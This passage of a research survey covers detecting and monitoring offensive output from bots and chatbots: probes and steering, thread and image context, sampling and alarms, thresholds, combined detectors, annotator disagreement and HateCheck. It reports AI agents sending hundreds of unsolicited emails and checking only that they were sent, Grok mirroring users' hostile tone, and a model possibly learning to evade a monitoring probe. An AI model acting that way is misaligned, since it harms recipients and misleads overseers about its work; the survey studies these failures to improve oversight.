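| GPT-J-6B | 50.89% | 36.21% | 13.35 | 15.31 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.25% | 53.93% | 30.01 | 30.16 |

Singh and colleagues attribute the failure on GPT-2 Medium to the model's small size. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DETOX, an earlier subspace method they tested, reduced the same model's toxicity to 24.49%. For Mistral-7B, intervening only when a classifier predicted toxicity helped. The toxicity score fell to 28.60%, and perplexity rose only to 8.58.

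Detoxify graded these outputs, which raises the same problem as Perspective did with DExperts. The study does not test for implicit hate, and it leaves subtle and culturally dependent harm to future work. In one of its examples, the prompt ended with the suspicion that a woman was "full". The original model finished the phrase with a swear word, and the output scored 0.93 for toxicity. The steered model wrote "of it" instead and scored 0.0006. The score fell almost to zero because the swear word was gone, but "She's full of it", though politer, still dismisses what the woman says as nonsense.

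Developers can also train a model to produce activations that a probe rates as harmless, but the model may learn to evade detection by the probe while still producing insults. In Wehner and Fritz's experiment, the share of toxic replies to 100 test prompts fell from 23% to 14% after preference training against one probe, and to 11% when a text classifier chose the preferred replies. After the probe-based training, new probes still separated toxic from harmless replies well, so the model had apparently not learned to hide toxicity. The researchers ran each version only once, and the difference of three replies in 100 between the two methods could easily be chance.

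### Who can use these methods

Streaming guards such as HaloGuard and Qwen3Guard are the easiest to adopt because they are separate models that compute their own activations from the generator's text. They work with any chatbot whose operator can interrupt a reply. *Kelp* (2025) discusses other streaming guards that save computation by reusing the generator's activations, but these require access to the generator itself.

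Probes, persona vectors and the subspace method also need that access. Anyone who runs an open model such as Mistral-7B can read and change its activations. A company that uses a closed model through an online service normally receives only text, and perhaps the probabilities of a few likely words. DExperts needs the probabilities of all candidate words at every step and the ability to change them before the model picks one. The developer of a closed model would have to build in the monitoring or steering.

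Sparse autoencoders are even harder to use, because someone has to train one for each model. OpenAI could do this for GPT-4o, but Vetter and colleagues had to choose open models for which other researchers had already published one. Methods that rely on a generator's internals would not have helped with @twoheadlines, which had no activations to monitor.

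## Offence that depends on the thread, the picture, the target or the timing

Most detectors analyse the words of an output or the state of the model writing them. But some outputs offend because of the post they answer, the picture they accompany, the person who receives them or the moment they arrive. A detector can find such offence only if it also receives this context.

### Two bots with harmless words

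The Twitter bot @StealthMountain searched for people who had written "sneak peak" and sent each of them the message "I think you mean 'sneak peek'". It started in November 2011 and had sent 16,900 corrections by late January 2012, according to a Slate article quoted by Zwicky (2012). Many recipients resented the corrections, and Veale reports that they called the bot a "busybody" and "the grammar police". The Daily Dot reports that one recipient had only linked to a newspaper story with the misspelling in its title, and told the bot to alert the story's author instead. The bot's owner marked the nastiest replies as favourites so that visitors could enjoy them.

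@EnjoyTheMovie had a database of films and their plots, and sent spoilers to people who were likely to see the film. Marginal Revolution's *Bots in everything* (2013) describes what is apparently the same bot under the name @EnjoyTheFilm, which searched for mentions of a film or television show and replied with a plot detail. Veale classes both bots as inner-regulated because neither could produce an insulting text, but their messages could still offend the people who received them.

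A detector that receives only the text must give the same result for identical messages. Suppose a bot sends 1,000 identical spelling corrections, 900 to strangers who resent them and 100 to people who asked for proofreading. The detector must either miss the 900 unwelcome corrections or block the 100 welcome ones. More training cannot solve this, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases.

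Language models can make the same mistake even when they write much better. In December 2025 the AI Village, a project in which AI agents operate computers, told its agents to do random acts of kindness. *Do random acts of kindness!* (AI Digest, 2025) recounts that they sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reproduces one, which politely thanks the programmer Rob Pike for his work on the Go language and other software. Pike responded with a furious, obscene post attacking both the email and the AI industry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop" to the thank-you email he received.

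Pike might have enjoyed the same letter from a colleague, so the sender matters too. The agents' goal required them to confirm that each act was appreciated, but according to AI Digest's summary, which a language model wrote, they mostly confirmed that the emails had been sent.

### What to monitor besides the words

These cases suggest four things that a program can check before it sends a message.

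| Signal | What went wrong | What the program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited contact | Strangers received corrections and thanks they had not asked for | Whether the recipient mentioned the bot, wrote to it or signed up |
| Choice of recipient | A person who shared a headline was blamed for its spelling | How the program found the recipient, and who wrote the words it is answering |
| Repetition | The same correction went out thousands of times | How often this person has heard from the bot, and how many copies of the text it has sent |
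| Moment | Plot details reached people before they saw the film | Whether the film is new, and whether the recipient asked about the ending |

The *Automation rules* of X, formerly Twitter, updated in April 2026, forbid automated replies based on keyword searches alone, which is how @StealthMountain worked. A bot may reply only to people who have asked for contact or clearly indicated that they want it. It may send only one reply per interaction and must let people opt out. In its *Developer Guidelines*, X tells developers to detect common opt-out phrases such as "stop", and AI reply bots need X's approval in advance. Since February 2026, X's API has accepted an automated reply only if the author of the original post mentioned or quoted the bot, according to PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026).

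A platform can avoid some difficult judgements about language by enforcing rules about behaviour. In January 2022 a bot called @wordlinator replied to people who had posted their scores in the word puzzle Wordle, insulting them and revealing the next day's answer. Twitter suspended it for unsolicited mentions, according to Inquirer's *Twitter suspends spoiler account for 'Wordle' answer reveal*, so it did not have to decide how rude the messages were or whether giving away the answer can be offensive.

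One person's consent to a reply does not cover everyone else in the conversation. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) gives "Define woke for this idiot" as an example of a request to Grok that it classes as harassment. Grok could answer with a neutral definition that a text detector would pass, but the definition would still serve as a put-down of someone who had not consented to the reply.

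Unsolicited contact can also be welcome. In 2024 Xe Iaso revived @StealthMountain on the social network Bluesky, with a note telling people to block the bot if they wanted it to stop. *The return of Stealth Mountain* reprints users' reactions, most of them friendly and some delighted to see the bot again. These are Iaso's favourites, so they do not represent recipients in general. Blocking also works only after the first correction has arrived. An operator who forbids all unsolicited replies will lose some harmless fun, but that seems a small loss.

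### The post above

Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 requests to Grok and its replies between March and May 2025. Users made 79.8% of the requests inside existing threads. Many of Grok's answers therefore have a meaning that depends on somebody else's post. The reply "Yes, exactly" is an extreme case:

| Post above the reply | Correct verdict on "Yes, exactly" |
|---|---|
| Not supplied | Harmless, as far as anyone can tell |
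| "The museum closes at six, right?" | Harmless |
| "So all Belgians are idiots?" | Offensive, because it endorses the insult |
| "So it's wrong to call Belgians idiots?" | Harmless, because it rejects the insult |

The same applies if the post above contains a slur. The bot can endorse it without repeating a single offensive word.

Pasting the parent post (the post being answered) in front of the reply does not let an ordinary toxicity classifier judge the reply reliably. The classifier would react to a word such as "idiots" in the parent and might flag "No, that's unfair" as readily as "Yes, exactly". A language model can be given the two posts with separate labels. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) has models rate comments from a news site this way, once alone and once with the parent. The second prompt tells the model to rate only the reply.

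That instruction prevents the model from flagging a reply for its parent's language, but a model that applies it too literally could miss a reply that endorses the parent's insult. A policy for a bot should add that agreeing with an insult counts as making it. An operator can then run the check with and without the parent. If the reply is flagged only when the parent is included, the offence depends on the thread.

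The choice of earlier post also affects what a detector can catch. Bobek and colleagues used Gemma 3, a Google model, to label the purpose of each request. They gave it the request, Grok's reply and one earlier post, preferably the first in the thread. This saves computation and usually identifies the topic. But if the first post is about football, the fifth insults Belgians and the sixth asks Grok whether that is right, the model never receives the insult. For detecting offence, the post being replied to is more useful than the first post, and a short thread can be supplied in full.

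When a bot replies in a thread, its operator should save the earlier posts along with the reply. If someone later deletes the post the bot answered, a reviewer can no longer tell what a reply like "Yes, exactly" referred to.

### A million tweets with Grok

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of offence in Grok's public replies, *@GROKSET*. They collected 182,707 threads containing 1,098,394 tweets, written by Grok and by users between March and early October 2025. They ran Detoxify on Grok's replies, with a threshold of 0.9 for general toxicity and most other categories.

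Detoxify flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%. It labelled 150 of them obscene, 117 generally toxic, 63 insulting and 36 sexually explicit. Three people read all the flagged replies to find out what led to them. Grok was rarely toxic unprompted, and the cases mostly followed two patterns.

The first was persona adoption, in which a user tells Grok to speak as a particular character. One user asked for a translation of a message about deadly floods in Nepal, with curse words and in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, and Grok complied. The second was tone mirroring, in which Grok copies a user's hostile or vulgar style. After a user swore at it, Grok also swore while explaining why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water. xAI had blamed part of Grok's antisemitic outburst in July 2025 on an instruction to match the tone of a post, so tone mirroring can have much worse results than swearing.

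Migliarini and colleagues also used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, because ordinary classifiers struggle with sarcasm and provocation. Gemini first judged whether a conversation was a discussion and whether it contained trolling. If it contained trolling, they prompted Gemini again to judge whether Grok had endorsed the troll or amplified harmful content. This is close to the question that "Yes, exactly" raises, but the paper gives no totals for these labels. The 0.09% comes from Detoxify alone, which scored the replies without their threads.

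The judge's definition of trolling is also inconsistent. Its instructions distinguish trolling from sincere argument but then require a "yes" if a conversation contains sarcasm, so a sincere critic who makes one sarcastic remark could count as a troll.

Migliarini and colleagues call their toxicity rate a conservative lower bound because X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them. If X had removed 366 toxic replies, the true rate would be about 0.18%, twice the reported rate. The category counts support this suspicion, since they include no identity attacks even though the study period covers the days in July when Grok praised Hitler.

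Two choices in the study may have contributed to that zero. The researchers collected only about half as many conversations in July as in most other months. Their program also gave each toxic reply the first category that fitted, and it checked for obscenity before threats and identity attacks, so a reply that swore at an ethnic group could be counted as obscene but not as an identity attack.

The 0.09% rate is a lower bound on how much Detoxify would have flagged, not on how much was offensive. The flood translation was still a message of sympathy, and some readers would find its swearing funny. Conversely, Detoxify would not flag a calm endorsement of an insult. The rate is good evidence that heavy swearing and open abuse were rare among the surviving replies, but it is little evidence about subtle offence.

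### Scoring users and models separately

A single score for a whole conversation does not show who was offensive. The score may be high when a user swears at a chatbot that answers patiently, and low when a chatbot insults a polite user once in a long exchange. The operator therefore needs separate scores for users and for the model.

In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) analysed 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. They scored each turn, meaning one message from the user or the chatbot, with both Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives the share of turns each tool flagged.

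| Chatbot | Detoxify, chatbot's turns | Detoxify, users' turns | OpenAI, chatbot's turns | OpenAI, users' turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.4% | 5.6% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Grok | 3.7% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| ChatGPT | 1.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Gemini | 1.3% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| All | 1.6% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 2.9% |

Which chatbot appears most toxic depends on the tool. Detoxify flagged Claude's turns most often and OpenAI's service flagged Grok's, though the Claude figures come from only 946 conversations. Yan and colleagues conclude that users' messages are generally more toxic than the chatbots' answers, but only Detoxify's results support this. OpenAI's service flagged the chatbots slightly more often than their users on every platform except Gemini. A likely reason is that it also detects violence and sexual content, which a chatbot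 may include in a long story without insulting anybody.

Grok's 3.7% here is about 40 times the rate in *@GROKSET*, although both studies used Detoxify. Yan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 rather than *@GROKSET*'s 0.9, and they studied conversations that people had chosen to share, which may be unusually funny or shocking. We therefore cannot tell from these rates whether Grok behaves worse in private than in public.

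On all five platforms, conversations with more toxic user turns also had more toxic chatbot turns, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Yan and colleagues interpret this as users eliciting toxic answers. Chatbots copying users' tone probably explains some of the correlation, but the topic could also explain some of it. If a user asks for help with a violent crime novel, both the user and the chatbot will use violent language without either copying the other's tone. A better test would be to send the same request in polite and rude wording and compare the answers.

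### Pictures and captions that are harmless alone

Pictures can produce emergent offence in the same way as the parts of a sentence. Consider two photographs, one of sleeping sloths and one of accountants at their desks, and two captions, "The accounts team at work" and "Sloths resting at the zoo":

| | Photo of sloths | Photo of accountants |
|---|---|---|
| "The accounts team at work" | insulting | harmless |
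| "Sloths resting at the zoo" | harmless | insulting |

A system that scores the picture and the caption separately and adds the scores cannot correctly classify all four pairings of two captions and two pictures. If the caption scores are a and z and the picture scores are s and p, flagging only the insulting pairs requires a + s and z + p to exceed the threshold while a + p and z + s stay below it. The first two sums would then total more than twice the threshold and the other two less, which is impossible because both totals equal a + z + s + p. The detector therefore has to process the picture and the caption together.

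*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) tests whether models can detect hate that depends on the combination of picture and text. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues took hateful memes and replaced the picture or the text to make harmless versions, so that neither part alone would reveal whether a meme was hateful. Half the memes in the test were hateful. A model given only the picture was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and a model given only the text was right 59% of the time. The best of their models that used both reached about 65%, compared with 85% for people. These models predate language models that accept images, so their scores are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of what current detectors can do.

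Veale points out that newer language models can describe an image in words, so one system can check another's pictures along with their captions. This would work on the sloth example, but it fails if the description omits the detail the insult depends on, such as a gesture or the identity of the person shown. A model that examines the picture directly should therefore be safer.

Bobek and colleagues gave Gemma 3 the text and images of each exchange, with still frames in place of videos. In classifying the purpose of each request, the model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.767, averaged over nine purposes and measured against the judgements of two research assistants. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of a category's requests that the model recognises and the share of other requests that it correctly leaves out, so guessing would score 0.5. The result is respectable for messy real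 posts, but only 0.4% of requests were harassment, so we can infer little from the average about how well the model recognised them.

Even a detector that processes both parts may also need the user's request. Another of the harassing requests was "Could you make this person bald and obese?" A picture of a heavy, bald man is harmless in itself, but this one is an insult because it is an altered photograph of somebody else, posted for others to laugh at. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of intimate images made without consent, keeps the earlier post, the user's request and Grok's reply together for each generated image. A detector needs all three as well, since no picture can show whether the person in it agreed to it.

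### Monitoring a live account

An operator who checks every post before publication will still miss some offensive ones, and has to notice when these become more frequent. Complaints are not a reliable sign of an increase. In *@GROKSET*, Grok's tweets drew about 37% fewer replies than people's tweets in the same threads, and nobody objected to the *Hamlet* remark.

A better method is to draw a random sample of posts every day and have people judge them, with the thread, the picture, the recipient and the time in front of them. Suppose they read 400 posts and find 6 offensive, a rate of 1.5%. Another sample of 400 might have contained 3 or 10, so the operator should report a range. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small rates. With n posts, an offensive share p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

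(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here the range is 0.7% to 3.2%. If the rate was 1% last week, a result of 1.5% is no reason to think the bot has become worse. The formula also assumes that the posts are independent, which twenty replies from one hostile thread are not. The operator should therefore take at most one reply from each thread, or the range will be too narrow.

If the reviewers find no offensive posts, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, where n is the number of posts they read. For 400 posts, that is 0.75%. To show that a rate is below the 0.09% in *@GROKSET*, they would have to read about 3,300 posts and find none offensive.

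Using software to label conversations first can reduce how many people have to read. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), one model labelled 124,757 conversations between programmers, a second step picked out doubtful labels, and people reviewed only about 1.5% of the conversations. This process identified 946 conversations, or 0.8%, as toxic. People never see the conversations that the software confidently mislabels, so an operator who uses this method still needs people to review a small random sample.

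The sample arrives too late to help in an emergency, but an automatic alarm can go off within the hour. Suppose a bot posts 1,000 replies an hour and its classifier normally flags 5 of them. If flags are independent, an alarm set at 15 flags an hour will go off by chance in about one hour in 4,400, or twice a year. If the flagged share rises from 0.5% to 2%, the alarm has about a 90% chance of going off in the first full hour. In practice, one abusive thread can produce a cluster of flags, so the operator should set the threshold from the bot's own history.

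This alarm reacts only to what the classifier can detect, so a flood of polite spoilers would not trigger it. The operator needs further alarms for the signals that exposed the other bots, such as a rise in messages to strangers, duplicate messages, blocks or replies of "stop". Some events, such as a death threat, should trigger an alarm the first time they occur.

The alarm has to lead to a stop switch, a control outside the model that ends all posting, including queued posts. In July 2025, the faulty code behind Grok's outburst had been live for 16 hours before xAI switched off the bot's text replies. An operator can easily stop a bot with a single account by withdrawing its permission to post. The agents in the AI Village were harder to contain. The project's co-creator, Adam Binksmith, told them to stop sending unsolicited emails, and they complied. Willison at first thought disabling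 their email accounts would have been better, but then realised that an agent with a browser could open a new one. A dependable switch for such agents has to cut off the whole computer.

A bot's operator should save offensive posts, along with their threads and pictures, before deleting them. Otherwise anyone who later measures how often the bot was offensive will get too low a rate, as Migliarini and colleagues suspect they did with Grok.

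## Setting thresholds, combining detectors and measuring what they miss

Offensive outputs are usually rare, so most of a detector's flags can be false alarms even if it performed well in tests. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000,000 outputs, and its operator runs a toxicity classifier that catches 95% of overt offence and 25% of subtle offence, with a false positive rate of 1%:

| Kind of output | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
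|---|---|---|---|
| Overtly offensive | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |
| Subtly offensive | 4,000 | 25% | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 995,000 | 1% | 9,950 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | 11,900 |

Only 1,950 of the 11,900 flagged outputs are offensive, a precision of 16%. Overall recall is 39%, because the classifier misses 3,000 of the 4,000 subtle cases.

The same classifier would score much higher on a typical test set. If half of the texts are offensive and 90% of those are overt, its recall is 88% and its precision is 99%. The scores are higher only because the test set contains far more offence, most of it easy to recognise.

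### Rarity in real posts

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured this drop on 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labeled each tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The detectors' average precision, meaning precision averaged over all levels of recall, was 9.4% on these tweets, 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of artificial test sentences.

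The gap overstates how much worse the detectors became. Ranking texts at random would give an average precision equal to the share of hateful texts, which is about 69% on the English version of HateCheck and 0.7% on the tweets. The detectors' 87.2% on HateCheck is therefore only moderately better than guessing, while their 9.4% on the tweets is about 13 times better. But an operator still has to deal with the false alarms. Tonneau and colleagues calculate that if moderators read the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find only 20 to 40% of the hateful tweets in most languages and countries. To find more than 80%, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets. The detectors were public and dated from 2024 or earlier, and platforms may have better ones of their own.

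### Choosing a threshold

An operator can choose a threshold by deciding how many harmless outputs it is worth losing to stop one offensive one. If blocking a harmless output costs B and publishing an offensive one costs M, blocking is worthwhile when the probability p that an output is offensive satisfies

p > B / (B + M)

Kazemi was willing to lose ten good jokes to stop one bad one, so for him M is ten times B and the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. A chatbot operator who considers both errors equally bad would block only outputs that are more likely than not to be offensive.

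The formula needs a real probability, but classifier scores, such as Perspective's, often aren't probabilities. The operator can estimate the probabilities by having people label a few hundred outputs from each score range. If 5% of outputs scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 are offensive and 12% of those between 0.7 and 0.8 are, the threshold under Kazemi's limit is about 0.7. Threats and mild stereotypes do different amounts of harm, so they may need different thresholds.

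### Two detectors in sequence

Suppose the operator of the invented chatbot lowers the threshold so that the classifier catches 99% of overt and 70% of subtle offence but also flags 10% of harmless outputs. The classifier then catches 1,840 more offensive outputs and flags 89,550 more harmless ones. That is about 49 harmless outputs for each extra offensive one, which is more than even Kazemi would accept.

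The operator therefore passes the flagged outputs to a language model and blocks only those the model also flags. The model catches 95% of overt offence and 80% of subtle offence, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs. The last row of the table assumes that the two detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

| Method | Overt | Subtle | Harmless | Total flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
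| Strict classifier | 950 | 1,000 | 9,950 | 11,900 | 16% | 39% |
| Loose classifier | 990 | 2,800 | 99,500 | 103,290 | 4% | 76% |
| Loose classifier, then language model, independent errors | 941 | 2,240 | 4,975 | 8,156 | 39% | 64% |
| Loose classifier, then language model, shared errors | 941 | 2,660 | 29,850 | 33,451 | 11% | 72% |

If the detectors' errors are independent, the combination catches far more offensive content than the strict classifier and blocks half as many harmless outputs. The language model reads only about a tenth of all outputs, which saves most of the cost of running it on every output.

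Independence here means that the language model is no more likely to misjudge a harmless text that the classifier wrongly flagged than any other harmless text. This is optimistic, because a harmless text that quotes an insult or contains a reclaimed slur can mislead both detectors. In the last row, the language model wrongly flags 30% of the classifier's false alarms instead of 5%, and precision falls to 11%. But recall rises, because the subtle insults that the classifier catches tend to be the easier ones, and the language model is assumed to recognise 95% of those. Compared with the strict classifier, the system now blocks about 12 more harmless outputs for each extra offensive one it stops, slightly more than Kazemi would accept.

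### Evidence that detectors share errors

Companies already use such sequences. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes one for a video platform, in which a lightweight model filters out low-risk videos and a larger model examines the rest. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) sends a large guard model the cases a small one is uncertain about. When the large model checked 43% of prompts and 35% of responses, the F1 scores were 77.4% for prompts and 65.0% for responses. When it checked 62% and 58%, they rose to 81.1% and 70.2%. An operator who needs the higher scores therefore has to run the large model on more than half of the traffic.

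Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a classifier and a language model make different mistakes by having the classifier-like model Jev and three language models grade essays, chatbot answers and dialogues. On 84 of the errors about which Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% if their errors had been independent. Sequences of judges that began with Jev often cut costs by more than half, but they beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points when the second judge was one of these three models. The study did not cover offensive language, where the models' errors may overlap more or less.

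For hate speech, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) found that four recent language models all misclassified the same HateCheck sentence 9.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Many of the sentences that all four misclassified insulted an individual without referring to a protected group. HateCheck labels such abuse as not hateful, but the models tended to label it as hate. An operator who wants to block all abuse would not count these as errors, though someone measuring hate speech would.

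Two judges can make the same mistake because they learned the same bias or because the text is hard for any judge. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that a count of joint errors cannot distinguish these explanations. In either case, a second detector does not help the operator. Choosing a better model may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more similar among accurate models than among weak ones, and also more similar among models from the same developer. The operator should therefore measure the language model's false positive rate on a sample of the classifier's false alarms, not on ordinary harmless text.

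### Checking what nobody flagged

If people review only the flagged outputs, the operator can calculate precision but not recall. In the case with independent errors, 991,844 outputs go unflagged and about 1,820 are offensive, nearly all of them subtly. The operator can find out about these only by having people read a random sample.

The sample has to be large, since only about 1 in 545 unflagged outputs is offensive. If reviewers read 10,000 and find 18 offensive ones, the Wilson interval for the number missed is about 1,130 to 2,820. Since the system caught 3,181 offensive outputs, this gives a recall between 53% and 74%. A sample of 1,000 would contain about two offensive outputs and be almost useless for estimating recall.

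It helps to sample the roughly 1,210 missed outputs that got past the classifier separately from the roughly 610 that it flagged but the language model cleared. If most misses got past the classifier, rewriting the language model's prompt will do little good.

A second detector cannot replace human reviewers in checking what the first one misses, because both may miss the same outputs. This problem is worst when developers use the same tool for filtering and evaluation, as they did with Perspective for some language models. Hartmann and colleagues criticise this practice as circular.

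### Whose judgement counts as correct

Recall and precision both depend on human labels, and people's identities and beliefs affect how they label. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) studied how people with a range of backgrounds and political views rated posts. More conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A classifier trained on these raters' labels would learn both errors, and the errors would count as correct on a test set labelled by the same people.

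Users of a dataset often cannot check for this. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half of them report nothing about who the raters were, and only three report the raters' political leanings.

It is sensible to choose raters from the group concerned, as Lommel and colleagues did for stereotypes, but those raters do not always agree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed language, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders is too simple because views differ within identity groups. For example, a gay rater may approve of a reclaimed word that offends other gay readers.

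### Agreement on overt and subtle offence

Raw agreement can be misleading when offence is rare. The three raters in *HateDay* agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets were plainly harmless. If two raters each labelled a random 5% of posts offensive without reading them, they would still agree on 90.5%. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

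The two careless raters would have a kappa of about 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

Annotators agree much less often on datasets with plenty of subtle offence. In *Latent Hatred*, three people labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate, and all three agreed on only 45.6% of tweets. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) describes a study of tweets collected through white supremacist hashtags and user names. The study's annotators disagreed mainly over whether a tweet was implicitly hateful or neutral, and a detector of subtle offence has to make this same distinction.

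Raters do not always disagree more about subtle cases. In the dataset behind *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021), which had a kappa of 0.40, raters agreed more often on implicit hate than on explicit hate. The researchers suggest this is because their instructions explained implicit hate in more detail, or because raters could not tell whether a slur was hateful or reclaimed. If the first explanation is right, clear instructions can reduce disagreement over subtle offence.

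Some disagreement between raters also has no effect on the decision to block. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain, a dataset with the labels hateful, offensive and normal. In the test set, they disagreed on 67.9% of the offensive posts, 50.5% of the hateful ones and 35.5% of the normal ones. Raters may have disagreed most about "offensive" partly because it is the middle category, with a neighbour on each side. But in 43% of the disputed test posts, every rater chose either "hateful" or "offensive", so an operator who wants to block both kinds can ignore those disputes.

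### Majority votes and soft labels

Most datasets reduce the raters' answers to one label, often by majority vote. If only a fifth of raters find the *Hamlet* remark demeaning, a majority vote labels it harmless. A classifier trained on this label gets no information about the objections. If most of the objections come from women, the label omits their view, however consistently they hold it.

Researchers who want to keep the disagreement among raters use soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes evaluations that compare these shares with a model's predictions, for example by adding up the absolute differences (the Manhattan distance). If three of five raters call a post offensive, its soft label is 0.6 offensive and 0.4 harmless. A model that predicts 0.95 offensive and 0.05 harmless and one that predicts 0.55 and 0.45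 both match the majority label, but the first has a distance of 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7 from the soft label and the second has a distance of 0.1.

Disagreement between raters also helps in interpreting test results, because a single score for the whole dataset hides the difference between clear and disputed cases. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) cites earlier experiments on tweets with five raters each, in which classifiers had an F1 of about 0.91 where all five agreed and 0.62 where they split three to two. On the split tweets, a classifier that agrees with the two raters in the minority is counted as wrong, so the lower score partly reflects the lack of a clear answer rather than a poor classifier.

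The main arguments against soft labels are that a bot must either publish an output or not, and that some disagreement between raters is carelessness. *Web(er) of Hate* offers a sensible compromise, which is to use a single label when raters apply a fixed set of rules, such as a company's policy, but not when the aim is to record how different people judge a text. An operator could keep every rater's answer and still make a clear decision, for instance by withholding any output that at least a third of raters from the targeted group find demeaning.

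### HateCheck and other functional tests

A functional test checks one specific ability with short, clear examples. For *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, and then wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 English sentences. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and 11 contain harmless ones that resemble them, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". A program generated many of the sentences by inserting the names of seven groups, one at a time, into templates.

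Five trained raters checked each sentence, and their agreement was high (kappa = 0.93) because the researchers had left out anything without a clear answer, including humour. The researchers also removed every template that had produced a disputed sentence.

The table shows the share of sentences that Perspective and a classifier trained on labelled tweets each classified correctly in some of the tests. The Perspective results use its identity attack score from December 2020.

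| Test | Correct label | Perspective | Tweet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly insulting description of a group | hateful | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| Implicit derogation of a group | hateful | 85.0% | 71.4% |
| Swearing without hate | harmless | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | harmless | 15.6% | 26.6% |
| Hateful statement reversed by "no" or "not" | harmless | 3.8% | 12.8% |

Perspective classified 76.6% of all 3,728 sentences correctly but misjudged almost every negated sentence, a failure that can't be seen from the overall accuracy. A developer can use the separate scores to decide what to fix, for example by adding negated sentences to the training data.

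Newer models do much better. The four that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 all had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. But only one of the 18 hateful tests covers implicit derogation, and it contains 140 of the 2,563 hateful sentences. A detector that missed all 140 and made no other mistakes would have a balanced accuracy of 0.973, higher than any of the four models scored. The overall score is therefore almost no evidence of how well a detector catches subtle offence. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a version for Southeast Asian languages, also found much lower scores on implicit derogation than on open insults. Models without special training often had an F1 below 0.5 on implicit derogation and on replies that condemn hate, while fine-tuned models generally reached 0.7 to 0.9.

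Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on a HateCheck test shows only that a detector lacks one weakness. HateCheck's sentences are also short and have no context, so it cannot test whether a detector catches a reply such as "Yes, exactly" that is offensive only because of what it agrees with.

Templates make it easy to compare groups. Wang and Song used 325 hateful templates and compared each model's errors for one group with its average errors for the other six on the same sentences. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Hy4 missed, for example, "I really can't stand women like you". In its explanations, it tended to describe such remarks as personal dislike, but it recognised an attack on a group when the same words named another group. This contrast appeared in 22 of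 the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women.

Hy4 is inconsistent whether "women like you" is about one person or about women in general, because the same reading applies to "immigrants like you". Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not close the gap, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic.

A bot-maker can write a small functional test for a particular bot, for instance by turning the *Hamlet* remark into a template that names women, men and accountants in turn.

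### The ADL AI Index

Other tests examine how a chatbot responds when a user brings up offensive ideas. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six chatbots in this way between August and October 2025. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports on more than 25,000 chats in 37 sub-categories of anti-Jewish bias, anti-Zionist bias and extremism. The chats consisted of survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and image interpretation.

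People and AI systems graded the chatbots' answers. In one task, researchers asked chatbots to summarize an article that denied the Holocaust and to give talking points supporting it. ADL's Daniel Kelley says in JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* that a chatbot scored higher if it refused and explained why, and lower if it complied. Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. On average, the chatbots did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries, where some argued for a hateful theory without any warning or counterargument.

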